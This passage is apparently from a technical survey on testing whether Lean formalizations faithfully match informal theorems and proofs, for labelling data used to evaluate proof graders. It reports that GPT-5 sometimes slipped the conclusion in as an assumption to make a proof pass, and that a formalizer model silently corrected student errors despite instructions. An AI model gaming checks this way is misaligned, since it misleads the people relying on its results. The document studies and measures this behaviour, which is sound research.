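A definition can also be empty, meaning that everything satisfies it. Lee and colleagues found 14 places where GPT-5 had defined a concept as `True`. If a local definition makes every group count as cyclic, the claim "every group of order 15 is cyclic" becomes trivially true, and any argument for it could pass. But "every cyclic group is commutative" becomes "every group is commutative", which is false, so a correct proof of the original claim fails. An empty definition therefore weakens a theorem when the concept appears in the conclusion and strengthens it when the concept appears in a hypothesis.

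Lee and colleagues also searched the output of five models for eleven textual signs of an empty or unfinished statement, such as a claim that some x exists with no condition on x. Between 0.6% and 4.6% of the theorems and definitions had at least one of these signs. Most unfaithful translations therefore state a substantive mathematical claim that differs from the original.

### How common these faults are

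Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, 10,318 problems in all, and reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically certified.

Most findings are only warnings. For example, a checker may try to prove that the divisor in a division is not zero and report a warning if it can't. The statement may still be fine, because something the checker does not examine may guarantee that the divisor is nonzero. The researchers examined 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand and judged 42 to be real problems and 13 to be false alarms. A certified finding, by contrast, comes with machine-checkable evidence of a serious defect, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

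Even the certified number may overstate how many distinct translation errors there are. Half of the certified findings (199) are axiom declarations in one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom asserts a fact without proof, so provers can cite it instead of proving it, which ruins the test. But the fact may still be a faithful translation of the original claim. The total also counts the same fault once for each version of a benchmark that contains it.

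The full version of FormalMath gives a cleaner figure of 141 certified findings in 5,560 problems, or about one for every forty problems, and none of the findings are axioms. The true share of unfaithful statements is probably much higher, because the checkers don't use the informal problem and so can't detect that half of a conclusion is missing.

The audit also shows that faults in both directions change results. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with certified faults. After corrections by hand, one solved 3 and the other 2. In ProofNet, where some statements were too weak, repairs lowered the provers' scores instead. The two effects can partly cancel in a prover's single pass rate, but not in a grader's two reported error rates, because weak statements inflate one and strong statements inflate the other.

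In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write small lemmas that Mathlib seemed to lack. Experts then examined 138 statements that none of the tested models had proved, and proved 107 of them. Among the other 31 statements, 25 lacked a hypothesis, such as a condition that a set is not empty or that a function can be integrated. Five were false as stated, and one seemed true but needed too much preparatory work.

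About 22% of the sample was therefore defective. The sample contained only statements that models had failed to prove, so this is not a general error rate. In a separate trial, reviewers read all 123 well-formed statements from one run and found only two that clearly lacked a hypothesis. The main audit was also poorly suited to finding weak statements, because they are easy to prove and so seldom remain unproved. GPT-5.1 wrote the lemmas directly in Lean, so there were no informal originals to compare them with.

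Translations of existing exercises more often produce statements that are too weak. Among Codex's 1,989 files, Lee and colleagues' judge flagged a conclusion as too weak 338 times and a missing hypothesis 305 times. It seems safest to expect both biases.

People make these mistakes too. When Lee and colleagues first wrote a statement by hand about the inverse of a product in a group, they kept the inverses in their original order instead of reversing them, which made the statement false in most groups. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents a collection of research conjectures in Lean, sorts roughly 290 misformalizations by cause. Of these, 103 came from details of how Lean represents types and operations, such as natural-number subtraction.

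### Claims that are ambiguous or false as written

A formal statement sometimes differs from the original claim because the original is flawed. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a test of how well models translate statements into Lean, lists 18 source statements that were false as written, lacked necessary context or used an undefined term. One refers to "any proper normal subgroup" but holds only for nontrivial ones. Two claims about products of spaces fail when one space is empty and the other is not compact.

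The algebra textbook that Lee and colleagues used contains a similar slip. For an odd prime p and a positive integer n, an exercise asks readers to prove that (1 + p)^(p^(n−2)) does not leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ. For n = 1, the exponent is 1/p, which makes no sense here. Lean turns 1 − 2 into 0, so the exponent becomes p⁰ = 1, and for p = 3 the statement falsely claims that 4 does not leave remainder 1 on division by 3. Aristotle found this counterexample, and the researchers added the condition that n is at least 2.

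Most teachers would call a proof that solves this exercise in the usual way, without mentioning n = 1, correct. If the exercise is translated literally, the theorem is false and the proof counts as incorrect, so every grader that accepted it appears too lenient. If the statement is repaired, the proof counts as correct, and a grader that rejected it because of the case n = 1 appears too strict, even though it was right about the text it was given.

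Other source errors cannot be resolved by reading the problem charitably. A ProverBench problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, the formula gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps x and u. Since the printed claim is false, no proof of it can be correct, and a grader that accepted one made a mistake.

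*Formal Conjectures* lists these cases separately, distinguishing conventions that an expert reader would supply from mathematical errors in the source. The researcher can apply the same distinction to labels by adding any condition that a competent reader would assume and leaving unchanged any claim that is wrong as stated. If the grader has not yet read the proofs, it should receive the amended wording. If it has already graded them, the researcher can report error rates both with and without the amended problems.

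An exercise may also be unclear about what counts as an answer. One in the same textbook asks students to prove Fermat's little theorem, that aᵖ and a leave the same remainder on division by a prime p, using Lagrange's theorem about the sizes of subgroups. Lee and colleagues wrote one formal version without Lagrange's theorem and another that includes it as an assumption, but neither requires a proof to use it. A student who uses the binomial theorem instead can correctly prove the formal statement, but a grader that takes the instruction literally will reject the proof. Before counting that as a false rejection, the researcher has to decide whether the grader was supposed to enforce the method.

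## Testing whether a formal statement is faithful

No single test can establish that a formal statement is faithful, so researchers combine several. In most of these tests, a language model, usually called a judge, compares the formal statement with the original. The judge reads only statements, unlike the grader being evaluated, which reads whole proofs.

A test can accept an unfaithful statement or reject a faithful one. Accepting an unfaithful statement is worse for labelling, because every proof of that statement may then get a wrong label, whereas a needless rejection only requires checking the statement again. For this reason, Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, compare tests by their accepted-error rate, the share of accepted statements that are unfaithful.

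They also recorded the model fees per statement: about 4 US cents for a direct comparison by GPT-5.5, about 7 for translation back into prose, and about 20 for a numerical test. Checks that run entirely in Lean have no model fees. An expert's time costs far more than any of these tests.

### Compilation

A statement compiles when Lean accepts it as well formed. Compilation catches misspelt names, missing brackets and operations applied to the wrong type of object, but it doesn't check whether the statement means the same thing as the informal original.

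In *Beyond Compilation*, an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 textbook statements using search tools and Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 of the translations, but two model judges accepted only 131. Three reviewers then read the 67 that compiled but were rejected by the judges, and by majority vote found 54 of them wrong.

Compilation is weaker evidence that a statement is faithful when the translator can see Lean's error messages. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them (83%). With the error messages and no other tool, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges accepted 127 (63%). An agent that keeps revising a statement until it compiles can easily change what the statement means.

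One of the agent's failures concerns a theorem about when a complex function g has a logarithm. Its second condition is that g sends every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version requires only that, for every loop in the domain, some loop starting from the matching point can shrink this way, and that loop need not be the image of the original. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so the condition is always true.

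A high step count is a warning sign that takes no extra work to obtain. Among agent runs with access to error messages, 83% of those that ended within two steps gave an accepted statement, compared with 11% of those that took 19 to 24 steps. The extra steps may not cause the errors, since hard statements take longer anyway, but a long run is still a good reason to look closely at the statement.

### Contradictions, one-line proofs and wrong answers

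The next least demanding tests look for statements that are too easy to prove. Lean can run its simplest automatic procedures on the statement, and if one of them proves what should be a hard exercise, the translation has probably left something out. But many faithfully translated exercises also have one-line proofs. When Mei and Douglas ran this test on translations from *Beyond Compilation*, it flagged 23 statements. Twelve were already labeled "incorrect", one had a defect nobody had noticed, and ten were false alarms.

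Lean can also search for a contradiction among the hypotheses. Finding one settles the question, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, because a contradiction may be hard to find. Once somebody has proved the theorem, Mei and Douglas run a sharper test by replacing the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiling the proof again. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

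This test caught an error in their Lean version of NIST's Digital Library of Mathematical Functions. One entry orders the zeros of a Fresnel integral in one quadrant of the complex plane by absolute value, but the translation ordered them by increasing real part. No such list exists, because the real parts get arbitrarily close to 0 and so no zero can come first. The theorem was therefore vacuously true, but its proof compiled and every model judge in the comparison accepted the statement.

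Mei and Douglas also planted impossible hypotheses in 20 other statements, and GPT-5.5 caught all 20. How well a judge detects planted errors is evidently a poor predictor of how well it detects subtle natural ones. Testing graders with inserted errors has the same problem.

If a problem has a final answer, the researcher can insert a wrong one and try to prove the resulting statement. If the proof succeeds, the hypotheses contradict each other or the statement doesn't determine the answer. The FormalMath sequence problem described earlier would fail this test with any answer, because its conditions contradict each other at n = 0. If the problem has no answer to replace, the researcher can try to prove the negation of the conclusion from the same hypotheses.

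*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) applies a close variant of this test to 303 short logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion follows from some premises. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each formalized every problem twice, once to prove the conclusion and once to refute it. If both formalizations are faithful, at most one attempt should succeed. On the 203 problems from one of the two collections, both attempts succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and the instructions. Faults in the collection itself, including seven sets of contradictory premises, caused most of these cases.

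A formal statement that is too strong usually passes all of these tests because it is hard or impossible to prove. Trying to *disprove* it can expose the problem, but if a disproof succeeds, a person must check whether the informal statement is also false.

### Direct comparison by a model

A judge can compare the original statement with the Lean statement. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked their judge whether the Lean statement implies the original and whether the original implies the Lean statement. The two answers show whether a bad translation is too weak or too strong. Meek, Ge and colleagues accept translations that are stronger than the original. This is reasonable for building a library, but not for labelling proofs, because a correct proof of the original may not prove the stronger statement.

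Their material was a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers. Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections. In one of the genuine errors, the agent had replaced a theorem about matrices of any size n with seven theorems, for n = 1 to 7. The sample is small, so the ten correct acceptances are compatible with a true error rate among acceptances of up to about a quarter.

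*Beyond Compilation* has larger samples. Its two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each score a translation from 0 to 10, and the translation passes if both give at least 9. On 59 translations by the AI prover Aristotle, this rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers 54 times. LeanScorer, an older method in which a model scores a statement piece by piece, matched it 45 times. Across this sample and another from the GPT-5.2 agent, people confirmed 111 of the 116 translations that the two judges accepted, so about 4% were wrong. The rejections were less reliable, as reviewers considered 16 of the 74 rejected translations faithful.

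Some wrong rejections, including both in the numerical analysis audit, come from ignorance of Mathlib's conventions. Supplying the conventions doesn't seem to help much. GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 of 16 wrongly rejected translations with the relevant Mathlib definitions as without them. Mei and Douglas cut the cost of GPT-5.5 by about two thirds by showing it 16 statements at a time, but its accepted-error rate rose on all three of their labelled datasets, for example from 15.7% to 22.2% on special functions.

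A rejection is also weaker evidence of a translation error when the translator is better. *Beyond Compilation* used GPT-5.2 to judge translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that had compiled, but two other judges, with Lean available for checking, classified only 4 of them as translation errors. Human reviewers had confirmed 53 of 64 rejections of translations by the older GPT-5.2 agent. The review of the newer models' translations is not neutral, because Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage and so reviewed its own translations. The review also missed about one error in six on earlier translations with human labels, but that rate is far too low to explain the difference in confirmed rejections.

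Simple arithmetic accounts for most of it. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of unfaithful statements and 10% of faithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, and 8% of its rejections are right. The judge has not changed at all. In general, if a share e of the translations is unfaithful, and the judge accepts a share m of unfaithful statements and rejects a share f of faithful ones, the share of its rejections that are right is

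e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Acceptances show the opposite pattern. The judge accepts 30 unfaithful statements among 660 (about 4.5%) in the first case and 1 among 892 (about 0.1%) in the second. An accepted-error rate measured on one translator's work therefore can't be assumed to hold for another's.

### Translation back into prose

In a back-translation test, one model sees only the Lean statement and translates it into prose, and a second model compares that prose with the original statement. Because the first model hasn't seen the original, it can't use it to fill gaps in the Lean version. Mei and Douglas also remove comments from the Lean code, since these often repeat the original wording.

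Back-translation depends on the first model reading Lean literally. If it renders Lean's `n^(3/2)` as "n to the power three halves", the comparison will miss that Lean has rounded the exponent down to 1. In one experiment, Mei and Douglas removed part of the source's content from 12 statements. GPT-5.5 caught all 12 by direct comparison, and back-translation caught 7. Back-translation costs more than direct comparison and isn't always better, but the two tests miss different errors.

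Back-translation with a model judge can overstate accuracy. The developers of Herald, a model that translates mathematics into Lean, used this method and reported 97% accuracy on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. In *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) reproduced the 97% but found only 67% of the translations correct when they checked them by hand. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) give figures for each half of the benchmark. The judge rated 97.5% of translations correct on the test half and 97.1% on the other, while Lean experts rated 62.7% and 69.7% correct.

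The same study suggests that the judge may have looked lenient because it had more translations to choose from than the experts did. Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem. The experts checked only the first one that compiled, while the judge seems to have had access to them all. When Herald had a single attempt, the judge was stricter than the experts, passing 49.6% of the test half, compared with their 55.3%. For another translator, Kimina, the judge passed 58.6% and the experts passed 88.1%.

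Much of the gap therefore probably comes from retrying. If a judge wrongly accepts one unfaithful translation in twenty, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of 20 bad attempts 64% of the time and at least one of 128 almost always. Real mistakes aren't independent, but more attempts still make a wrong acceptance more likely. A researcher who asks for new translations until the judge approves one is selecting for the judge's mistakes, so the accepted-error rate measured on first attempts no longer applies. The models in that test are also old by now, but retrying is a danger with newer judges too.

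### Numerical instances

Many statements are about numbers, so a program can evaluate them at sample points and look for one where they fail. Mei and Douglas convert Lean statements into Python for this purpose. The test catches wrong signs, shifted indices, misplaced constants and the kind of rounding that misled Tao, if the conversion preserves Lean's arithmetic.

The test's flags are unusually reliable. On ProofNet, it flagged 85 statements, all of which a separate audit had labelled incorrect. On the translations from *Beyond Compilation*, it flagged 41 labelled "correct", and expert review found a defect in every one.

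In most of those 41 cases the defect was in the source. One statement says that for a suitable function f there is a single constant C such that the error of a certain polynomial approximation is at most C|z|^(m+1), for every degree m and every z in the unit disc. For f(z) = e^z and m = 1, the error is |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without bound as z approaches 0. The judges were right to call the Lean version faithful, because it makes the same false claim as the source. The numerical test checks only whether a statement is true, so somebody still has to compare each flagged statement with its source. But the researcher also needs to know if the source is false before labelling any proofs.

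The test doesn't catch statements that are weaker than the original. Of the two bad translations in the previous section, `too_strong` fails almost immediately, but `too_weak` passes at every point, as does a statement that covers a narrower range of numbers than the original. The test also can't handle most limits and infinite sums.

Mei and Douglas combined the numerical test with direct comparison, back-translation and the searches for empty statements, and rejected a statement if any of these checks found a problem. The table compares this combination with GPT-5.5 alone.

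| Dataset | Wrong among accepted: GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong among accepted: all tests | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged: all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| ProofNet | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The first row overstates how well the method works. Of the 289 incorrect statements about special functions, 76 were in the dataset because the researchers' own numerical or emptiness tests had found them, so those tests were bound to do well. The second row is hard to interpret because its "correct" and "incorrect" labels are GPT-5.2's grades. ProofNet is the fairest comparison because its labels come from somebody else's audit. There the full set of tests still let through 14 wrong statements among 153. However, more than half of the statements in that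 dataset were wrong, and a good modern translator would make fewer errors for the tests to miss.

### Proof of equivalence

If a trusted formal statement already exists, a researcher can use Lean to check whether a new translation is equivalent to it. The researcher tries to prove each statement from the other. If both proofs succeed, they establish equivalence without relying on a judge's opinion.

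Logical equivalence is a weak test of faithfulness, because any two true theorems imply each other: one can prove the second without using the first. The full theorem about even sums and `too_weak` are both true, so they are equivalent in this sense, though `too_weak` is a much weaker claim. A test called BEq reduces the problem by requiring each proof to use the other statement and by limiting the proof search. A proof could still use the other statement without needing it, so passing the test strongly supports faithfulness but does not quite guarantee it.

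If BEq fails to prove two statements equivalent, we can't conclude that they differ. *Beyond Compilation* used BEq to compare 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with 183 other accepted translations of the same claims. BEq proved 113 equivalent and left 70 undecided. It succeeded on all 46 pairs written in essentially the same form, but on only 67 of the 137 written differently, which are the pairs people most need help with.

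Trusted formal statements are rare, because a researcher who has one usually doesn't need a new translation. Equivalence proofs are more often useful for comparing two translations with each other. The review of GPT-5.2's rejections found ten cases in which GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected what looked like the same statement from the other model. Lean proved nine of the ten pairs equivalent, so at least one grade in each of those nine pairs was wrong. In one pair, the translations were identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 gave one a 10 and the other a 2.

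In another case, a textbook says that two continuous functions from X to Y that agree on a dense subset are equal if X is Hausdorff, a condition that keeps distinct points apart. The condition should be on Y. Both models faithfully reproduced the error, but GPT-5.2 gave one translation 4 and the other 10. Regrading does not fix this. After each rejected translation was graded five more times, a majority of the grades still rejected 37 of the 50 that the review had found faithful, and accepted 2 of the 4 with real errors.

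### When one model supplies the labels for another

When a language model approves the translations used to label proofs, scoring a model grader against those labels partly measures one model against another. For example, the Lean version of the exercise on uniform convergence states only pointwise convergence. If the model approving the translation overlooks the difference, a grader from the same model family may overlook it too and accept a student's proof of the weaker claim. The label and the verdict would then agree, so comparing them would not reveal either mistake.

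The size of the effect depends on how often the labels and the grader are wrong about the same proofs. In the earlier example, weak statements caused 23 of 230 incorrect proofs to be labeled "correct". The grader's measured false acceptance rate stayed at 35% because those 23 were spread evenly over the proofs it had accepted and rejected. If all 23 had been among the 80 it wrongly accepted, the measured rate would have been 57/207, or 28%.

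This is a milder problem than letting a model grade the proofs directly, because the judge only has to compare two short statements and the kernel checks the reasoning. But the evaluation can still become circular by accident. The labels in the ProofNet comparison came from outside, whereas GPT-5.5's low accepted-error rate on the *Beyond Compilation* data partly reflects its agreement with GPT-5.2. Meek and colleagues found a clearer case when they audited another team's formalized textbooks. For 1,834 of the 1,864 statements, the only prose available was a description written by the translation system itself, so comparing the Lean with that description mainly tests whether the system's own outputs are consistent.

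A similar risk arises when one model both writes the statement and proves it, because an easier reading of the original makes the proof easier. Kim and colleagues looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 when each wrote the statement and proof together, and found no systematic exploitation. The models mostly reported failure when told to prove a conclusion that didn't follow.

The results were different when the model first fixed the formal statement and its assumptions, then proved the result in a second step. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added an assumption at the second step, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Such additions are immediately visible when the text before the proof is compared with the text after it. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed anything at the second step, but it mistranslated premises at the first, where there was no earlier version to compare with and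 a model judge could miss the errors. In one single-step run, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, did not object. The model has unusual freedom in these puzzles because it has to invent every predicate and assumption, so the rates may be lower for statements built on Mathlib.

Using a judge from a different model family than the grader helps, but less than hoped. According to the review in *Beyond Compilation*, Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected 29 of 49 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected without a translation error to justify it. Some of those concerned defective textbook claims, where a rejection is understandable, but the two families still share many mistakes. Judges from several developers also accepted the faulty Fresnel statement. Keeping the translator, judge and grader in separate families still makes sense, because it at least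 removes the mistakes peculiar to one family.

The most direct remedy is human review of the statements alone, which takes much less work than expert marking of proofs. For QEDBench, an expert would read 272 short pairs of statements instead of more than 1,300 proofs. Reviewers also make mistakes, however. On Aristotle's translations, pairs of reviewers agreed between 76% and 91% of the time. In *Beyond Compilation*, checks in Lean later showed that the reviewers' majority vote had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, one of which had dropped the condition a ≤ b and was false without it.

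Mechanical tests are good at finding that kind of mistake. A counterexample or a derived contradiction is evidence regardless of who or what produced it, because anyone can check it. The numerical test in *Beyond LLM Judge* used two or three model calls per statement. If a model sets up the calculation badly, the result will usually be a false alarm that a person can trace. If the bad setup hides a fault instead, the other tests may still find it.

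### An order of tests and the error to report

Because each test misses things that others catch, a statement should go through all the tests that apply to it. Running the cheap ones first saves money, since a statement that fails can go back for repair before anyone pays for the rest. A sensible order is:

1. Compile the statement, record how many steps it took, and save the exact text.
2. Have Lean look for a contradiction in the hypotheses, a disproof of the statement and a suspiciously short proof. If the problem has an answer, try to prove a wrong one.
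3. Have a model from a different family than the grader compare the statement with the original, one implication at a time. Add a back-translation.
4. Evaluate the statement at sample points where that is possible.
5. If a trusted statement or a second independent translation exists, try to prove equivalence.
6. Have an expert who hasn't seen the grader's verdicts read every flagged statement and a random sample of the others. With a few hundred statements, the expert can simply read them all.
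7. Once there is a formal proof, confirm that the statement's text hasn't changed and repeat the search for contradictions with the placeholder conclusion.

The researcher should fix the number of translation attempts in advance; Herald's 128 attempts illustrate why. The researcher should also send flagged statements to the expert instead of discarding them. In the special functions dataset, the combined tests flagged almost half of the correct statements, and discarding those would change which proofs the grader is tested on.

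An evaluation should report, with a confidence interval, the share of statements in the random sample that passed every automatic test but that the expert found unfaithful. The two audits in *Beyond Compilation* found 5 errors in 116 accepted translations, which gives an interval of roughly 2% to 10%. Even if the expert finds no errors in a sample of 50, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. If an expert has read every statement, a second expert can reread a sample to estimate how many errors the first one missed.

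The researcher should count weak and strong statements separately because they distort different error rates. The researcher should also count the proofs attached to each faulty statement, since one bad translation of an exercise with 40 graded proofs can produce more wrong labels than ten bad translations with one proof each.

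## Checking that the formal proof follows the graded argument

A flawed argument can receive the label "correct" even when the formal statement is faithful and the kernel accepts the proof. The formalizer may fill a gap in the argument, prove the theorem by another route, or let an automatic procedure prove a step whose stated reason is false. These are all forms of silent repair, in which the formal proof is sound where the informal one is not, and Lean's output doesn't show the difference. Tests of the statement can't detect silent repair because they don't cover the argument.

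### One flawed proof, two labels

Cabral, Do and colleagues (2025), in *ProofFlow*, discuss a short proof that the square of an odd integer leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. Here is a version with an error added:

> Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k. So n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k(k + 1) + 1. Since k is even, k(k + 1) is even, so k(k + 1) = 2m for some integer m. Therefore n² = 8m + 1.

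The integer k is not always even. For example, k is 1 when n is 3. But k(k + 1) is always even, because one of any two consecutive integers is even, so the step is true even though the reason given for it is false.

A formalizer who wants a finished proof might write this:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (hn : Odd n) : ∃ m, n ^ 2 = 8 * m + 1 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hn
  have h1 : n ^ 2 = 4 * (k * (k + 1)) + 1 := by rw [hk]; ring
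  have h2 : Even (k * (k + 1)) := Int.even_mul_succ_self k
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h2
  exact ⟨m, by rw [h1, hm]; ring⟩
```

The line `h2` cites a Mathlib fact about consecutive integers. The formal proof follows the informal one almost line by line, but it omits the words "since k is even". The informal proof gets the label "correct", and if a grader rejected it because of the claim about k, that counts as a false rejection.

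A formalizer who translates what the author wrote has to state that claim separately:

```lean
lemma k_is_even (n k : ℤ) (hk : n = 2 * k + 1) : Even k := sorry
```

No proof can replace this `sorry`, because n = 3 and k = 1 satisfy the assumption but 1 is odd. The same counterexample refutes the informal sentence, so the label is "incorrect".

An automatic prover might instead check the possible remainders of an odd number on division by 8. These are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and their squares, 1, 9, 25 and 49, all leave remainder 1. This proves the theorem without using k, so it provides no information about the argument in the box.

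### How often formalizers repair errors

In classroom trials of *LeanSide*, experts compared each step that students had written with its Lean translation. They found 18 unfaithful translations among 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 among 117 incorrect ones (19%). In twelve cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean can't express such a product, so the model kept revising the statement until it compiled, which corrected the student's error. The model did this despite being instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the step was wrong.

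In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed a single number or symbol in whole proofs of competition problems, such as "2x = 14" to "2x = 16", and had seven systems translate the altered proofs. For the five systems that were theorem provers or general models, an average of only 6.3% of the outputs containing either the original or the altered version kept the alteration. The two systems built for translating proofs did better, at 41.8% for ProofBridge and 26.1% for ProofFlow. ProofBridge still translated one altered step, "Rewrite 4 as 5²", as 4 = 2². When Gui and colleagues deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion, the systems supplied the missing reasoning in 57% to 86% of the classifiable cases on miniF2F.

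These rates may overstate the problem, because the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, and a finished proof containing a false step cannot compile. But the usual tools also favor code that compiles. The repair loop in *ProofBridge* (2025) checks whether the Lean code compiles and whether the formal theorem matches the original, but not whether the proofs match. The prompt for the translating agent in *AIPROVER* ranks a faithful statement with a finished proof as the best outcome, and asks the agent to follow the informal proof's structure "where you can". Those instructions are sensible for building a library, but they encourage the agent to repair errors silently, which is a problem when the aim is to label the original argument as correct or incorrect.

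*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests the translation of single steps. The researchers took 12,784 steps from correct solutions, had a language model make an invalid version of each, and asked eight systems to translate both versions into Lean statements without proofs. If a prover then proved the translation of an invalid step, they counted it as a silent correction. The four models fine-tuned for autoformalization often made silent corrections, and Goedel, the best of the four at translating valid steps, generally made the most. The four general-purpose models made far fewer.

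The corrections can be hard to see. In one step that assumed 3ˣ = 5, the researchers changed the value in the conclusion from the correct 45 to 51. Kimina had declared x a real number when given the correct value, but declared it a natural number when given the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion follows from it.

Both experiments tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it translated whole proofs, it restored the original number about 95% of the time, but when it translated single steps, it was one of the two most faithful systems. In the single-step test, it didn't have to prove anything, and it didn't see the rest of the solution, which might have shown the right value. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a formalizer should translate one step at a time and not also do the proving.

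Silent repair raises the measured false rejection rate, just as overly weak statements do. It may also lower the measured false acceptance rate, because small errors are probably both easier to repair and easier for a grader to miss. In the earlier example, the grader wrongly accepted 80 of 230 incorrect proofs. If the formalizer repairs half of the 230, including 60 of those 80, the measured false acceptance rate falls from 35% to 17%.

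### A dependency graph for the proof

Cabral and colleagues designed the ProofFlow system to keep a formal proof close to the original argument. It works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the theorem and proof into conditions, definitions, intermediate claims and conclusions. It rewrites each as a self-contained sentence and records which earlier items it depends on. The result is a graph with an arrow from each premise to whatever uses it. The system checks that the graph has no circles and that the proof uses every item except the conclusions.
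2. A second model translates each item into Lean, with `sorry` in place of any proof. Each claim becomes a separate lemma that has only its recorded premises as assumptions.
3. A prover tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof.

The restriction on premises is meant to stop the prover from bypassing steps in the argument. In the correct version of the proof about odd squares, the author expands n² and then factors the result. When Cabral and colleagues gave the prover all the earlier steps, it derived the factored form directly from n = 2k + 1, making the expansion redundant. The shortcut was harmless here, but if an author wrongly claimed that one line follows from another, the same shortcut would hide the mistake.

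The first stage has to make each stated reason a separate claim, because restricting the premises does not expose every false reason. For example, "k(k + 1) is even" is true for every integer k, so a prover can prove it from any premises. If the first stage treats "since k is even" as a comment on this claim, every lemma in the flawed proof passes. The check catches the error only if "k is even" is a separate claim.

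To score a translation, Cabral and colleagues average over the n steps of the proof:

ProofScore = (1/n) Σ fᵢ cᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is a model judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how faithfully the Lean lemma expresses step i. The syntax term cᵢ is 1 if the lemma and its proof compile, and 0 otherwise. The structure term dᵢ is 1 if the step uses the same premises as in an accepted graph of the original proof, and 0 otherwise. The step's score is the product of the three terms, so a step that fails on syntax or structure scores 0 even if fᵢ is high.

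On 184 undergraduate problems, ProofFlow scored 0.545. The version without restricted premises scored 0.417, translating the whole proof at once scored 0.123, and translating it line by line scored 0.072. Some of ProofFlow's lead comes from how it was scored. The researchers set dᵢ to 1 for every step when the system enforces its own graph, so mistakes in the graph don't lower the score. The systems also ran on different models. Even with ProofFlow, all the steps compiled in only 37.5% of the proofs.

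ProofScore is also unsuitable for labelling proofs. A faithful translation of a flawed proof should contain a lemma that nobody can prove, which lowers the score, while silently repairing the flaw raises it. A researcher can still use the score's three parts separately, first using faithfulness and structure to decide whether to accept the translation, then using Lean's result to label the proof.

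In rough outline, ProofFlow's error detector attributes an error to the translation if the lemma's faithfulness rating is below 0.6. If the rating is high enough but the prover fails, the system tries to prove the negation and treats success as evidence that the informal step is wrong. In the best configuration, it proved the negation for 2.2% of 1,737 steps. One of these steps equates 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ with (a² − b²)(a − b), although the left side is three times the right.

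But splitting a proof into lemmas does not prevent the formalizer from repairing errors. In tests by Gui and colleagues, ProofFlow restored the original number or symbol in 67% to 80% of classifiable cases. One possible cause is the first stage, where a model that has read the whole proof rewrites each step in its own words and may correct it before any Lean is written.

### Lean as evidence about single steps

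*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a grader that reads a proof and identifies its first wrong step, using Lean as one source of evidence. A model first splits each step into smaller inferences, under instructions to correct nothing and to keep every constant, assumption and word such as "only" or "unique". Experts checked 50 of these decompositions and found that 43 preserved the proof's first error, so errors can still disappear at this stage.

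The system then records, before and after each inference, what the proof has assumed and what it still has to prove. Checking every inference in Lean would take too many resources, so a model picks out the suspicious ones, which make up about 31% of all inferences on the olympiad problems. It turns each into one or more obligations, which are explicit statements that must hold if the inference is sound. An obligation may be that the cases in a split cover everything, or that a proposed example has the required property.

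The system must check each new claim before using it as a premise. In the flawed proof about odd squares, the step "since k is even, k(k + 1) is even" contains two claims. The first is that k is even whenever n = 2k + 1, and the second is that k(k + 1) is even whenever k is. The first is false, so a system that checked only the second would wrongly pass the step.

A model translates each obligation into Lean, and a model judge scores the translation:

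S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol

S_prem measures how well the Lean statement preserves the obligation's assumptions, and S_conc measures how well it preserves the conclusion. The judge rates each assumption and each part of the conclusion from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (same meaning), and S_prem and S_conc are the respective averages. S_hol is the average of five overall ratings, for whether the statement concerns the same inference, concerns the same objects, keeps the direction of implication, keeps assumptions and conclusions in their original roles, and is substantive.

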